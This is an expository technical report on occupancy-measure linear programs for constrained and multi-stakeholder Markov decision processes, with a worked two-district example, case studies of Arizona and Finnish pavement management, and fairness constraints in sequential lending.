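# Occupancy-measure convex programs for choosing constrained and welfare-maximizing policies in Markov decision processes

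## Markov decision processes and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step, the system is in one of several states, a decision-maker takes an action, and the system moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the standard problem, a single reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the goal is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

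Many decisions affect more than one party but leave room for only one policy. A repair crew, for example, cannot be in two districts at once, so someone has to decide what counts as an acceptable compromise between the districts and then compute a policy that achieves it. This computation is a convex problem if the unknowns are how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, but not if they are the probabilities of taking each action in each state. A maximization problem is convex when any mixture of two allowed solutions is also allowed and the objective is concave, meaning that a mixture scores at least the corresponding average of the two scores. A solution that no small change can improve is then the best one overall. The visit frequencies make up the policy's occupancy measure, and every party's expected return is linear in them. Guaranteeing one party a minimum return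 therefore leads to a linear program, and maximizing a concave measure of overall welfare leads to a convex one.

Such programs are also relevant to AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot give high assurance about a capable AI system, because testers can miss serious failures. They propose equipping the system with a world model, which describes how its actions affect the world, a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification relative to the model. An MDP is a small world model, and a list of minimum expected returns is a simple specification. For a finite MDP with known probabilities, a verifier can check a policy by solving linear equations for its expected returns and comparing them with the minimums. Dalrymple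 and colleagues also want the specification to encode society's risk criteria, ideally settled by collective deliberation, which brings in many stakeholders with different rewards. The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Reward functions also limit what the specification can express, since they typically cannot capture, for example, properties that involve counterfactuals.

### Policies, discounting and stakeholder value

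A finite MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a), a starting distribution ρ over states, and a discount factor γ ∈ [0, 1) (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*). *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) models people with conflicting values by giving each person i a separate reward function rᵢ and keeping the other components, including the states, actions and transitions, the same for everyone.

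A stationary policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and these probabilities are the same at every step. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state. More general policies can also depend on the time step or on the whole history of states and actions.

Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. With the first step numbered 0, the value of policy π to stakeholder i is

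```
Vᵢ(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]
```

where E is the expectation over everything random. The factor 1 − γ only rescales, so that a reward of one unit at every step has a value of exactly 1. Agarwal and colleagues leave it out, and their values therefore run up to 1/(1 − γ).

The running example in this report has two districts, A and B. One service crew starts in A, and at each step it either stays or moves to the other district. The discount factor is 0.9. Each step of staying in A gives stakeholder 1 a reward of one unit, and each step of staying in B gives stakeholder 2 a reward of two units. Moving takes one step and gives neither stakeholder a reward.

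Suppose the crew leaves A with probability p at every step and, once in B, never returns. It works in A at step t with probability (1 − p)ᵗ⁺¹, because it must have chosen to stay t + 1 times in a row. Stakeholder 1's value is therefore

```
0.1 · Σₜ 0.9ᵗ (1 − p)ᵗ⁺¹ = (1 − p) / (1 + 9p)
```

which equals 1 when p = 0 and 0 when p = 1. Halfway between, at p = 0.5, a concave function would have to reach at least 0.5. This one is at about 0.09. The trouble comes from multiplication: the probability of any path through the states is a product of the action probabilities along it, and a small change in one of them affects all later steps too. Agarwal and colleagues prove the general point with a small MDP in which the value is not concave, either in the action probabilities themselves or in softmax scores, the unconstrained numbers that many learning algorithms adjust and then convert into probabilities.

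Gradient methods can still find an optimal policy for a single reward, even though the problem is non-concave. The same paper proves that the gap between a policy's value and the best possible value is at most a constant times the largest first-order improvement still available. A policy that no small change improves is therefore optimal, provided the starting distribution gives enough weight to the states that matter. With exact gradients, natural policy gradient comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) iterations, whatever the number of states. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 iterations. These single-reward guarantees do not by themselves cover a floor under somebody else's value, or an objective that combines several values nonlinearly. In those cases it helps to optimize over different variables.

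### The flow equations

The discounted occupancy measure of a policy assigns to each state-action pair the number

```
μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)
```

and these numbers sum to one. A story about stopping makes the definition easier to hold on to. Imagine that after every step the process ends with probability 1 − γ and otherwise goes on. Then μ(s, a) is the probability that the last step before the end consists of taking action a in state s. With a discount factor of 0.9 such a process lasts ten steps on average.

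Linearity of the return follows from the definition. The expected reward at step t is the sum over all pairs of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) times rᵢ(s, a). Weighting by (1 − γ)γᵗ and adding over t gives

```
Vᵢ = Σ over (s, a) of μ(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a)
```

so a stakeholder's value is a dot product of occupancies and rewards. No product of unknowns remains.

Not every list of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the crew cannot spend time in B without first getting there. The flow equations capture this. Take a state s′ and add up its occupancies over all actions. The contribution of step 0 is (1 − γ)ρ(s′). At every later step, the probability of being in s′ is the sum, over all pairs at the step before, of the probability of that pair times P(s′ | s, a). Each later step also carries one more factor of γ than the step before it. Collecting the terms gives one equation per state:

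```
Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ · Σ over (s, a) of P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)
```

The left side is the discounted probability of leaving s′ through its actions, and the right side is the probability of entering it, either at the start or from other state-action pairs. Adding the equations over all states shows that the occupancies sum to one, so a separate constraint for this is unnecessary.

Maximizing one stakeholder's value subject to the flow equations and μ ≥ 0 is a linear program. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, write it as maximizing Rᵀx subject to (D − γP)x = α and x ≥ 0, where D sums x over the actions in each state and α is the starting distribution. Their x lacks the factor 1 − γ, so it sums to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Both conventions are common, and a threshold copied from one into the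 other will be wrong by that factor.

Solving the linear program takes far less computation than trying policies one by one. An MDP with 20 states and 3 actions has 3²⁰ deterministic policies, about 3.5 billion, while its linear program has 60 unknowns and 20 equations.

Some applications have no natural discount factor and use the long-run average reward per step. The starting-state term then drops out of the flow equations, and a separate equation must constrain the occupancies to sum to one. Alamdari and colleagues treat the discounted and average-reward versions side by side.

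The average-reward version is also the older one. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, Manne (1959) used unknowns xᵢⱼ for the joint probability of being in state i and taking decision j. The journal version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), worked through an inventory problem and noted how close linear programming is to dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method of solving for the value of each state. D'Epenoux (1963), in *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, combined the two methods for discounted costs. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in their later handbook chapter *The Linear Programming Approach*, also credit De Ghellinck. They add that the first papers used the dual program, which restates Bellman's equations and has the values of states as its unknowns, but Manne's abstract describes the joint probabilities instead.

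### Getting the policy back

A list of frequencies is not yet something a crew can follow. To recover a policy, divide each occupancy by its state's total:

```
π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ over b of μ(s, b)
```

The policy never reaches a state whose total occupancy is zero, so any choice of action works there. Alamdari and colleagues give all actions equal probability in such states.

The set of all nonnegative solutions of the flow equations is the occupancy polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. Every policy's occupancy measure lies in it. The converse takes a short argument. Pick any point μ in the polytope, compute π by division, and let d(s) be the total of μ over the actions in s. Substituting π into the flow equations gives

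```
d(s′) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ · Σ over s of d(s) P_π(s′ | s)
```

where P_π(s′ | s) is the probability of going from s to s′ under π. The state totals that π really produces solve the same system. Suppose the two solutions differed. Their difference would have to reproduce itself after passing through the transition probabilities and shrinking by the factor γ. Transition probabilities only move quantities around and never increase their total absolute size, so the difference must be zero. Hence π produces exactly μ, and the polytope contains the occupancy measures of policies and nothing else.

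The derivation of the flow equations does not require the policy to be stationary, so a policy that depends on past states and actions also has an occupancy measure in the polytope. Dividing its state-action occupancies by the state occupancies gives a stationary policy with the same occupancies and hence the same value for every stakeholder, so remembering the past cannot improve expected returns. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, make the same replacement in models where the state can vary continuously, such as an inventory level or a sum of money. The stationary policy depends on the current state, so this convex formulation no longer applies when the state is only partially observed.

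The corners of the polytope, which are the points that are not mixtures of two other points in it, are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, a 2024 paper on shaping rewards, proves this. If a deterministic policy's occupancy measure were a mixture of two others, both would have to be zero wherever it is zero, since occupancies cannot be negative. In every state the policy visits, the other two measures could then put weight only on the action it takes, so all three policies would behave identically and the measures would coincide. Conversely, each corner is the unique maximizer of some linear function, which can be treated as a reward. Every MDP with a single reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy measure.

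Wolfe and Dantzig (1959), in *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain*, had already proved a version of this by counting variables and equations. In their problem, each state has a list of alternative transition distributions, each with a cost, and the planner must choose one per state to minimize the long-run cost. Their linear program allows fractional weights on the alternatives. But a solvable linear program always has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than independent equations, and they showed that such a solution has at most one positive weight per state. It therefore also solves the original problem, which doesn't allow fractional weights.

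Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the matching results for long-run averages and also show that the policies at neighboring corners differ in the action at exactly one state. They assume that under every stationary policy the process settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. The two-district example does not satisfy this assumption, because a crew that never moves stays in whichever district it started in, so the discounted version is safer there.

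These results hold for an MDP of any size, but solving the program requires one unknown per state-action pair. Modern deep reinforcement learning cannot do this and instead adjusts the parameters of a neural network. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the map from those parameters to occupancies is highly non-convex, so the search is local even when the objective is concave in the occupancies. They therefore consider nonlinear objectives less of a concern, since the algorithms in use already rely on small local steps. The non-convexity also means that the convex program's guarantee of reaching the global optimum does not carry over to the network.

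### The two districts solved

The example has four unknowns: staying in A, moving from A, staying in B and moving from B. Write m for the occupancy of moving from A and k for that of moving from B. The flow equation for A is

```
μ(A, stay) + m = 0.1 + 0.9 · [ μ(A, stay) + k ]
```

and the one for B is

```
μ(B, stay) + k = 0.9 · [ μ(B, stay) + m ]
```

Solving them gives μ(A, stay) = 1 − 10m + 9k and μ(B, stay) = 9m − 10k. With rewards of 1 and 2, the stakeholder values are

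```
V₁ = 1 − 10m + 9k
V₂ = 18m − 20k
```

If the crew makes no return moves, k is zero and the values are (1 − 10m, 18m). Since μ(A, stay) cannot be negative, m can range from 0 to 0.1. When m = 0.1, the crew leaves A immediately, so the move gets a tenth of the total weight and working in B gets the other nine tenths.

The occupancy polytope is a triangle in the two remaining free unknowns, m and k. The four deterministic policies correspond to its three corners, because the crew's choice in B doesn't affect the occupancy measure if the crew never goes there.

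| In A | In B | m | k | Values (V₁, V₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| stay | move | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| move | stay | 0.1 | 0 | (0, 1.8) |
| move | move | 0.526 | 0.474 | (0, 0) |

In the last row the crew shuttles back and forth forever and does no work.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good for every stakeholder and strictly better for one of them. The values of all such policies form the Pareto frontier. Here the combination 1.8V₁ + V₂ settles which policies belong to it. Substituting the formulas above, the terms in m cancel and leave

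```
1.8V₁ + V₂ = 1.8 − 3.8k
```

Every policy with k = 0 reaches the maximum, 1.8. Any policy that was better than one of these for one stakeholder and no worse for the other would exceed 1.8, so no such policy exists. A policy with k > 0 wastes steps going back to A and falls short of 1.8. A policy without return moves can match its V₁ and give stakeholder 2 more, so the crew should not go back to A under any compromise. The frontier is therefore exactly the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1.8), which the values (1 − 10m, 18m) trace out as m goes from 0 to 0.1.

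The midpoint of the segment, m = 0.05, gives each stakeholder half of their best possible value, namely (0.5, 0.9). Dividing m by the total occupancy of A, 1 − 9m, gives a moving probability of 0.05/0.55 = 1/11, so the crew should leave A with a chance of about 9% at each step and then stay in B. Averaging the action probabilities of "never leave" and "leave at once" would instead give a moving probability of one half and values of about (0.09, 1.64). The 1/11 rule is the stationary policy with the same expected values as tossing a fair coin at the start and then either staying in A for good or leaving at once.

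The most common way to combine stakeholders is to add up their values. Without return moves the sum is 1 − 10m + 18m = 1 + 8m, and return moves only lower it. The sum is largest at m = 0.1, where the values are (0, 1.8) and stakeholder 1 gets nothing. Alamdari and colleagues object that doubling one person's reward function can change which policy maximizes the sum, even though that person's ranking of policies stays the same. In the two districts, if we count stakeholder 1's rewards in half-units, so that each step of staying in A gives a reward of 2, the sum becomes 2 − 2m. The crew then never leaves A, and stakeholder 2 gets nothing.

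Adjusting the weights does not produce a compromise either. A weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ is linear in m, so its maximum is at one end of the segment unless w₁ is exactly 1.8 times w₂, in which case all points of the frontier tie. Luo and Pappas criticize the usual practice of sweeping through weights to map a frontier for the same reason, because the weighted problems lead to corners, while the best point for a nonlinear objective may lie between them. Their theorem for long-run averages shows that if the objective improves whenever one stakeholder gains and nobody loses, the best policy is a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies as there are stakeholders. With two districts, the best policy is therefore "never leave", "leave at once", or a mixture of the two. Choosing a particular mixture requires either a constraint or a welfare function that is not a weighted sum.

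## Arizona's highways: least cost under condition standards

Arizona's transport department used constraints to settle a compromise of this kind for its 7,400 miles of highway. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes the planning model that the department introduced in fiscal year 1980–81. *A Markov Decision Modeling Approach to a Multi-Objective Maintenance Problem* (Golabi, 1983) lists the planners' conflicting aims as public safety and comfort, the preservation of money already invested in roads, and state and federal budget policy. The department set standards for the condition of the network and looked for the cheapest policy that met them, as Wang and Zaniewski (1996) explain in their review of the system, *20/30 Hindsight*. It did not combine the aims in a weighted sum.

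### The linear program

In an MDP for road maintenance, the state is the condition of a stretch of road and the actions are the possible treatments. Arizona's original system had 17 rehabilitation treatments, and its description of a road's condition included the recent change in cracking. Over a year, traffic and weather tend to worsen a stretch's condition, while treatment tends to improve it. The transition probabilities describe both effects.

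The occupancy μ(s, a) has a concrete meaning here. It is the share of the network that is in condition s and receives treatment a in a given year. If c(s, a) is the cost per mile, the long-run problem is

```
minimize    Σ over (s, a) of c(s, a) μ(s, a)

subject to  Σₐ μ(s′, a) = Σ over (s, a) of P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)   for every s′
            Σ over (s, a) of μ(s, a) = 1
            Σ over good s, all a, of μ(s, a) ≥ g
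            Σ over bad s, all a, of μ(s, a) ≤ b
            μ(s, a) ≥ 0
```

The first two constraints are the flow equations for long-run averages and the requirement that the shares sum to one. Together they describe a network whose mix of road conditions stays the same every year, even as individual roads deteriorate and are repaired. The next two constraints are the standards, which require at least a share g of the network to be in good condition and at most a share b to be in bad condition.

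Each standard is a limit on an expected return. Suppose a stretch of road earns a reward of 1 for every year in good condition and 0 for every other year. Its long-run average reward is the share of time it spends in good condition, which is the left side of the third constraint. This problem is a constrained MDP, because the planner optimizes one expected return while others must meet thresholds. Every return is linear in the occupancies, so each threshold adds one linear constraint and the problem remains a linear program.

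Finland's road administration built a similar system covering 45,000 kilometers of road. *Finnish Experience with a Pavement Management Optimization System* (Tapio, Äijö and Thompson, 1992) describes it as loosely based on Arizona's. For asphalt roads, the system used five classes of bearing capacity and three each of surface defects, rut depth and roughness, which gave 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 conditions. With eight treatments, the program for one type of road had at most 135 × 8 = 1,080 unknowns, few enough for the microcomputers of the time. Planners could set a minimum and maximum share of roads in each class and limits on the budget.

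The Finnish objective also included drivers' costs, such as travel time, fuel and wear on vehicles. For busy roads in southern Finland, the optimal long-run plan raised the share of road in the smoothest class from 8.1% to 76.0%, but it also raised the share with ruts deeper than 19 millimeters from 2.8% to 18.3%. A plan with a low total cost can therefore have results that an agency would not want to defend. The agency can rule them out by setting a maximum share for the deepest ruts, but it then has to accept a higher total cost.

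### Savings and forecasts

In 1982, Golabi and his coauthors reported that the Arizona system saved $14 million in its first year, almost a third of the state's budget for preserving roads. They forecast savings of another $101 million over the next four years. *Robust Maintenance Policies for Markovian Systems under Model Uncertainty* (Kuhn and Madanat, 2005) cites a higher figure from a 1987 OECD report, more than $200 million over five years. Any such figure depends on an estimate of what the department would have spent without the system, which nobody could observe. Golabi and his coauthors were also assessing their own work. Kulkarni was at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, which shared a management science award with the department for the system, and Way worked for the department.

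Better evidence on the model's predictions comes from *Probabilistic Behavior of Pavements* (Wang, Zaniewski and Way, 1994), which estimated new transition probabilities from the state's road records and corrected some flaws in the original ones. It found that the Markov model described actual pavement behavior satisfactorily. By then Arizona had 13 years of data. Engineers dropped the recent change in cracking from the definition of a road's condition, because it did little to predict deterioration, and reduced the number of treatments from 17 to 6. The flaws in the original probabilities are a reason to be careful with the 1982 forecast.

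### How much randomization the constraints require

One treatment for each road condition would be enough without standards, but the best policy that meets them may have to split roads in the same condition between two treatments. Counting the variables shows that there are few such splits.

An MDP with n states and K inequality constraints gives a program with n flow equations and K inequalities. A slack variable, a nonnegative unknown that measures how much room a constraint has left, turns each inequality into an equation, so the program has n + K equations. (In the long-run average version, one flow equation is redundant, and the equation that makes the shares sum to one replaces it.) As in Wolfe and Dantzig's argument, some optimal solution has no more positive variables than equations, so at most n + K occupancies are positive in that solution.

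Suppose first that the policy visits every state. Each state then has at least one positive occupancy, which accounts for n of them. At most K remain, and each corresponds to an extra action in a state that already has one. So **K constraints require at most K extra actions in total**, however large the MDP is.

Unvisited states do not change the result. If a state has zero occupancy, nothing flows into it, so its flow equation contains none of the positive variables. We can delete both the state and its equation and count again. The slack variables tighten the bound, because a constraint that does not hold with equality has a positive slack variable, which takes up one of the K remaining places. So only constraints that hold with equality can force the policy to randomize.

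The four measures of condition in the Finnish system have 14 classes in total. Even if a limit on every class and a limit on the budget all held with equality, some optimal plan would need at most 15 treatments beyond one per condition, so at least 120 of the 135 conditions would have a single treatment. Other optimal plans may randomize more, and some algorithms return one of those.

The planner can also implement the same policy by drawing one of at most K + 1 deterministic policies at random at the start and following it forever, where K is the number of constraints that hold with equality. These constraints can reduce the dimension of a face of the occupancy polytope by at most K, so a corner of the constrained region must lie on a face of the original polytope with at most K dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point on such a face is a mixture of at most K + 1 of its corners,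 and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove the K + 1 bound for a much wider class of models. In these models, states and actions can vary continuously, and nonnegative costs add up without discounting until the process reaches a state where it stops for good. Under some policies the process may never stop and occupancies may be infinite, so the proof needs an assumption that rules out such policies as optimal solutions.

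### A floor for stakeholder 1

In the two-district example, maximizing the sum of the two values left stakeholder 1 with nothing. Suppose the planner now guarantees stakeholder 1 a value of at least 0.4. With m for the occupancy of moving from A and k for that of moving from B, the problem is

```
maximize    V₁ + V₂ = 1 + 8m − 11k
subject to  V₁ = 1 − 10m + 9k ≥ 0.4
```

together with the flow equations. The constraint allows m to be at most 0.06 + 0.9k. Return moves thus buy some extra room for m, but they cost more than they bring in: with m at its limit, the sum is 1.48 − 3.8k. The optimum is k = 0 and m = 0.06, with values (0.4, 1.08).

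The total occupancy of A is 1 − 9m = 0.46, so the crew should leave A with probability 0.06/0.46 = 3/23, or about 13%, at each step and then stay in B. Three occupancies are positive: 0.4 for staying in A, 0.06 for moving and 0.54 for staying in B. This matches the limit of one for each of the two states plus one for the constraint. The equivalent lottery is between two deterministic policies, "never leave" with probability 0.4 and "leave at once" with probability 0.6.

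The only stationary deterministic policies that meet the floor are those in which the crew never leaves A. Their sum is 1, whereas randomization gives 1.48.

The linear program can also show that no policy meets a given set of standards. Every policy satisfies 1.8V₁ + V₂ ≤ 1.8, so if stakeholder 1 has a floor of 0.4, stakeholder 2's floor can be at most 1.08. With a higher floor, no point of the polytope satisfies all the constraints, and the solver reports that the program is infeasible. Someone must then lower a standard or find more resources.

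### From shares to individual roads

If the solution splits a road condition 30 to 70 between resurfacing and routine maintenance, crews can resurface 30% of the miles in that condition instead of choosing an action at random for each mile. But the solution doesn't specify which miles to resurface. Medury and Madanat (2013), in *Incorporating Network Considerations into Pavement Management Systems*, regard this as a limitation of the Arizona approach, since engineers have to translate the shares into decisions about particular roads by judgment or with further software.

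Modeling every road separately would answer the question but require an enormous amount of computation, because ten roads with eight possible conditions each have 8¹⁰ joint conditions, more than a billion. Medury and Madanat therefore describe an intermediate method, in which the planner chooses a specific treatment for each road in the current year, works with shares for all later years, and solves the program again every year. This method remains optimal for dividing up a budget, but it no longer guarantees an optimum when the constraints concern particular roads. For example, a requirement that two parallel routes not close at the same time cannot be expressed in terms of shares for future years.

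Arizona eventually replaced its system for a related reason. Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006) judge the probabilistic approach adequate for its original purpose in their report for the state, *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*. But the department now also wanted support for maintenance operations and individual repair projects. The new software, made by Stantec, the consulting firm that prepared the report, predicts the condition of each road section with curves fitted to past data and selects treatments with decision trees. It gives the department more detail about each project, but users need engineering experience to set its many parameters. One of the software's two modes still looks for the lowest funding that achieves specified performance levels.

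Later practice did not necessarily follow a least-cost plan. *Demonstrating the Application of Life Cycle Planning (LCP) on a Pavement Network* (Ram, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2021) compares several strategies for Arizona and describes one, which funds the worst pavements first, as very similar to the department's historical practice. That strategy leaves only about 14% of the money for preservation treatments, which can delay major repairs. The standards have kept their form. In 2020, by national measures, 47.9% of Arizona's Interstate lane-miles were in good condition and 0.4% were in poor condition.

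### Constraints that hold only on average

An expected return is an average over possible outcomes, and for a large road network the actual outcome is close to this average. Suppose each of 7,400 one-mile stretches has an 80% chance of being in good condition, independently of the others. The share in good condition then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 7,400), or about half a percentage point. A department that wants to be fairly sure of meeting an 80% standard can aim for an expected share of 81%.

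Independence is a strong assumption, though. A harsh winter damages many roads at once, and an error in the transition probabilities affects every road in the same condition. Including more miles of road does not average out either effect. Kuhn and Madanat stress that the probabilities remain uncertain even with good data, since factors such as construction quality are hard to measure. Tapio and colleagues estimated the effects of doing nothing from road records, but relied on interviews with engineers for the other treatments.

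A single system has no such averaging. The two-district example has one crew, which goes through only one run. Under the lottery, stakeholder 1 gets nothing in 60% of possible runs. If the crew instead leaves A for good with probability 3/23 at each step, stakeholder 1's return is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, where N is the number of steps the crew stays. That return is below 0.4 when the crew stays four steps or fewer, which happens in about half of all runs. Both policies satisfy the constraint exactly, but only on average across runs. Similarly, a controller allowed to spend 1% of its time in a dangerous state could satisfy the limit by avoiding that state in 99 runs out of 100 and spending all of the remaining run in it.

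The simplest remedy is a safety margin. Raising the floor from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the best sum from 1.48 to 1.40. This loss of 0.8 per unit of floor is the constraint's multiplier. A margin protects against small errors in the model, but it does much less for individual runs. With the higher floor, stakeholder 1 still falls below 0.4 in 38% of runs.

Memory is more effective in this example. If the crew stays in A for exactly five steps and then moves to B, nothing is random, so stakeholder 1 gets 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41 in every run. The sum is only slightly below the optimum.

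| Policy | Expected values (V₁, V₂) | Sum | Runs with stakeholder 1 below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery at the start, 0.4 to 0.6 | (0.40, 1.08) | 1.48 | 60% |
| Leave A with probability 3/23 | (0.40, 1.08) | 1.48 | 50% |
| Leave A with probability 1/11 | (0.50, 0.90) | 1.40 | 38% |
| Stay five steps, then leave | (0.41, 1.06) | 1.47 | 0% |
| Never leave | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0% |

Remembering the past cannot improve expected returns, but it can change how much returns vary between runs. The general method for controlling this variation is to add the accumulated return and the time step to the state. For a planning period of fixed length, the probability of finishing below a threshold is then the probability of ending in certain states. A limit on that probability is linear in the new occupancies, so the problem is again a linear program. A planner can also constrain the average return in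 the worst 5% of runs, known as conditional value at risk. But with 100 levels of accumulated return and a 20-year plan, Finland's 135 conditions would become 270,000 states, and rounding to 100 levels introduces some error.

Some guarantees for every run require no extra states. If the average time spent in a dangerous state must be zero, every run must avoid that state, because time cannot be negative and so no other run can offset a bad one. The planner enforces this by deleting the actions that could lead there. This works only if the system can avoid the state with certainty. No maintenance policy can ensure that a road will never crack, so a zero limit on cracked road would make Arizona's program infeasible.

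None of these methods protects against wrong transition probabilities. Kuhn and Madanat let each probability differ from its estimate by up to a chosen amount and look for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. They note that assuming the worst for every road in a large network may be too expensive, so they also allow a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Their formulation covers a single road without network-wide standards. Adding the standards is difficult because the flow equations contain the transition probabilities, so an occupancy measure that is achievable under one set of probabilities may not be under another.

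## Lending under group fairness constraints: multipliers as implicit weights

Each of Arizona's standards limits a single quantity, such as the share of roads in bad condition. A lender may instead have to meet a requirement that compares how often it offers loans to two groups of applicants. The comparison has to cover more than one decision, because a refusal now can weaken an applicant's position later. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, modeled this feedback as an MDP and added the fairness requirement to the linear program for occupancies. Like any constraint in a linear program, the requirement has a multiplier, which acts as an extra weight on the group it protects.

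### The loan model

Each run of the MDP follows one applicant, who applies for a loan at every step. The state consists of the applicant's group (majority or minority) and the bank's belief about the probability of repayment. The belief is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, which work like running counts of repayments and defaults. Its mean is α/(α + β).

If the bank offers a loan, a repayment adds 1 to α and a default adds 1 to β. If it denies the loan, β grows by a fixed amount (0.1 in the simulations) to represent the damage a refusal does to the applicant's finances. An applicant with α = 7 and β = 3 has an estimated repayment probability of 70%. A repayment raises it to 73%, a default lowers it to 64%, and a denial lowers it to 69%.

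The bank's reward is its expected profit minus a penalty for risk. The applicant's reward is 1 for a loan offer and 0 for a denial, so a group's value is the discounted share of steps at which its members receive an offer. Demographic parity requires the two groups' values to differ by at most ε. Equal opportunity applies the same limit to qualified applicants only.

If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of majority and minority applicants, and r is the applicant's reward, demographic parity adds one line to the linear program:

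```
−ε  ≤  (1/q₁) · Σ over majority (s, a) of μ(s, a) r(s, a)
     − (1/q₂) · Σ over minority (s, a) of μ(s, a) r(s, a)  ≤  ε
```

This is linear because no action changes an applicant's group. The majority states have total occupancy q₁ under every policy, so the divisor is constant. Wen and colleagues prove that the program finds an optimal fair policy whenever a fair policy exists.

They distinguish their constraint, which equalizes groups, from those of ordinary constrained MDPs, which bound a cost. With fixed groups the difference is small. If each state-action pair has reward r/q₁ in majority states and −r/q₂ in minority states, the expected return is exactly the gap between the groups, so two ordinary threshold constraints can cap the gap at ε. Only one of them can hold with equality when ε is positive, so by the counting argument for Arizona's program, some optimal fair policy randomizes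 in at most one state.

A fair policy may have to randomize. In one of the paper's examples, majority members have a value of 0.5 whatever the decision-maker does, while minority members get 0 or 1 depending on a single action, so the groups' values are equal only if a coin toss decides that action. In other MDPs, no policy is fair. For loan offers, a fair policy always exists because the bank can approve everyone with the same probability.

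### What the simulations found

Wen and colleagues fitted the initial beliefs to data on FICO credit scores and compared four policies with a cap of 0.1 on the gap.

| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap in loan offers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize reward, ignore group | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Constrain the gap, ignore effects on later states | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Constrain the gap, include those effects | 10.40 | 0.10 |
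| Same approval probability in every state | 10.00 | 0 |

A policy that ignores feedback therefore exceeds the cap, and by a larger proportion when the cap is tighter. Its gap was about 40% over a cap of 0.1, and with a cap of 0.025 it was 0.052, more than twice the limit. These figures come from a heuristic search that can handle infinitely many beliefs but may stop at a local optimum. The linear program needs a finite model, so the researchers also ran it on a version with rounded and bounded counts. There, a cap of 0.01 reduced the reward from 0.69 to 0.68 and the gap from 0.26 to 0.01.

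These results illustrate the method more than they describe actual lending. The researchers chose values by hand for the harm of a denial, the bank's risk aversion and the amount of early data on each group, because estimating the dynamics would have required records of the same people over time.

Fairness sometimes costs a lender more than this. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study a lender that must keep the average credit scores of two groups close together. When the lender makes only one round of decisions, this requirement can cost it almost all of its profit, even if the two groups start with nearly identical scores. Over many rounds, the cost can be low if the lender invests in applicants who bring an expected loss now but whose scores are likely to rise. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Jabbari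 and Wang's requirement applies to scores rather than loan offers.

### Which fairness constraints are linear

A group's approval rate is S/D, where D is the discounted number of qualified applicants in the group and S is the discounted number of them who receive a loan. Both are linear in the occupancies. A minimum rate of 80% means S/D ≥ 0.8, which becomes S − 0.8D ≥ 0 after multiplying by D. A floor or cap on one such ratio is therefore a linear constraint.

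Requiring two groups to have equal approval rates generally makes the set of allowed occupancy measures nonconvex, because a mixture of two fair measures can be very unfair. Let Sᵢ be the expected number of qualified applicants approved in group i, and Dᵢ the expected number who are qualified. The constraint S₁/D₁ = S₂/D₂ then becomes S₁D₂ = S₂D₁, which has products of unknowns on both sides. Suppose that under one policy the bank approves 90 of 100 qualified applicants in group 1 and 9 of 10 in group 2, a rate of 90% for both. Under another policy, which leads to different credit records and so different numbers of qualified applicants, it approves 1 of 10 in group 1 and 10 of 100 in group 2, a rate of 10% for both. If the bank chooses between these policies by tossing a fair coin, the expected numbers give approval rates of 91/110 (83%) for group 1 and 19/110 (17%) for group 2.

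The constraint remains linear in two special cases. The first is when no policy can change the denominators, as in the loan model of Wen and colleagues, where they are the sizes of the groups. The second is when someone fixes the common rate in advance. Requiring both rates to lie between c and c + δ takes four linear constraints, and two rates differ by at most δ exactly when some c satisfies all four. For a small model, a planner can solve one linear program for each of 100 values of c and keep the best result.

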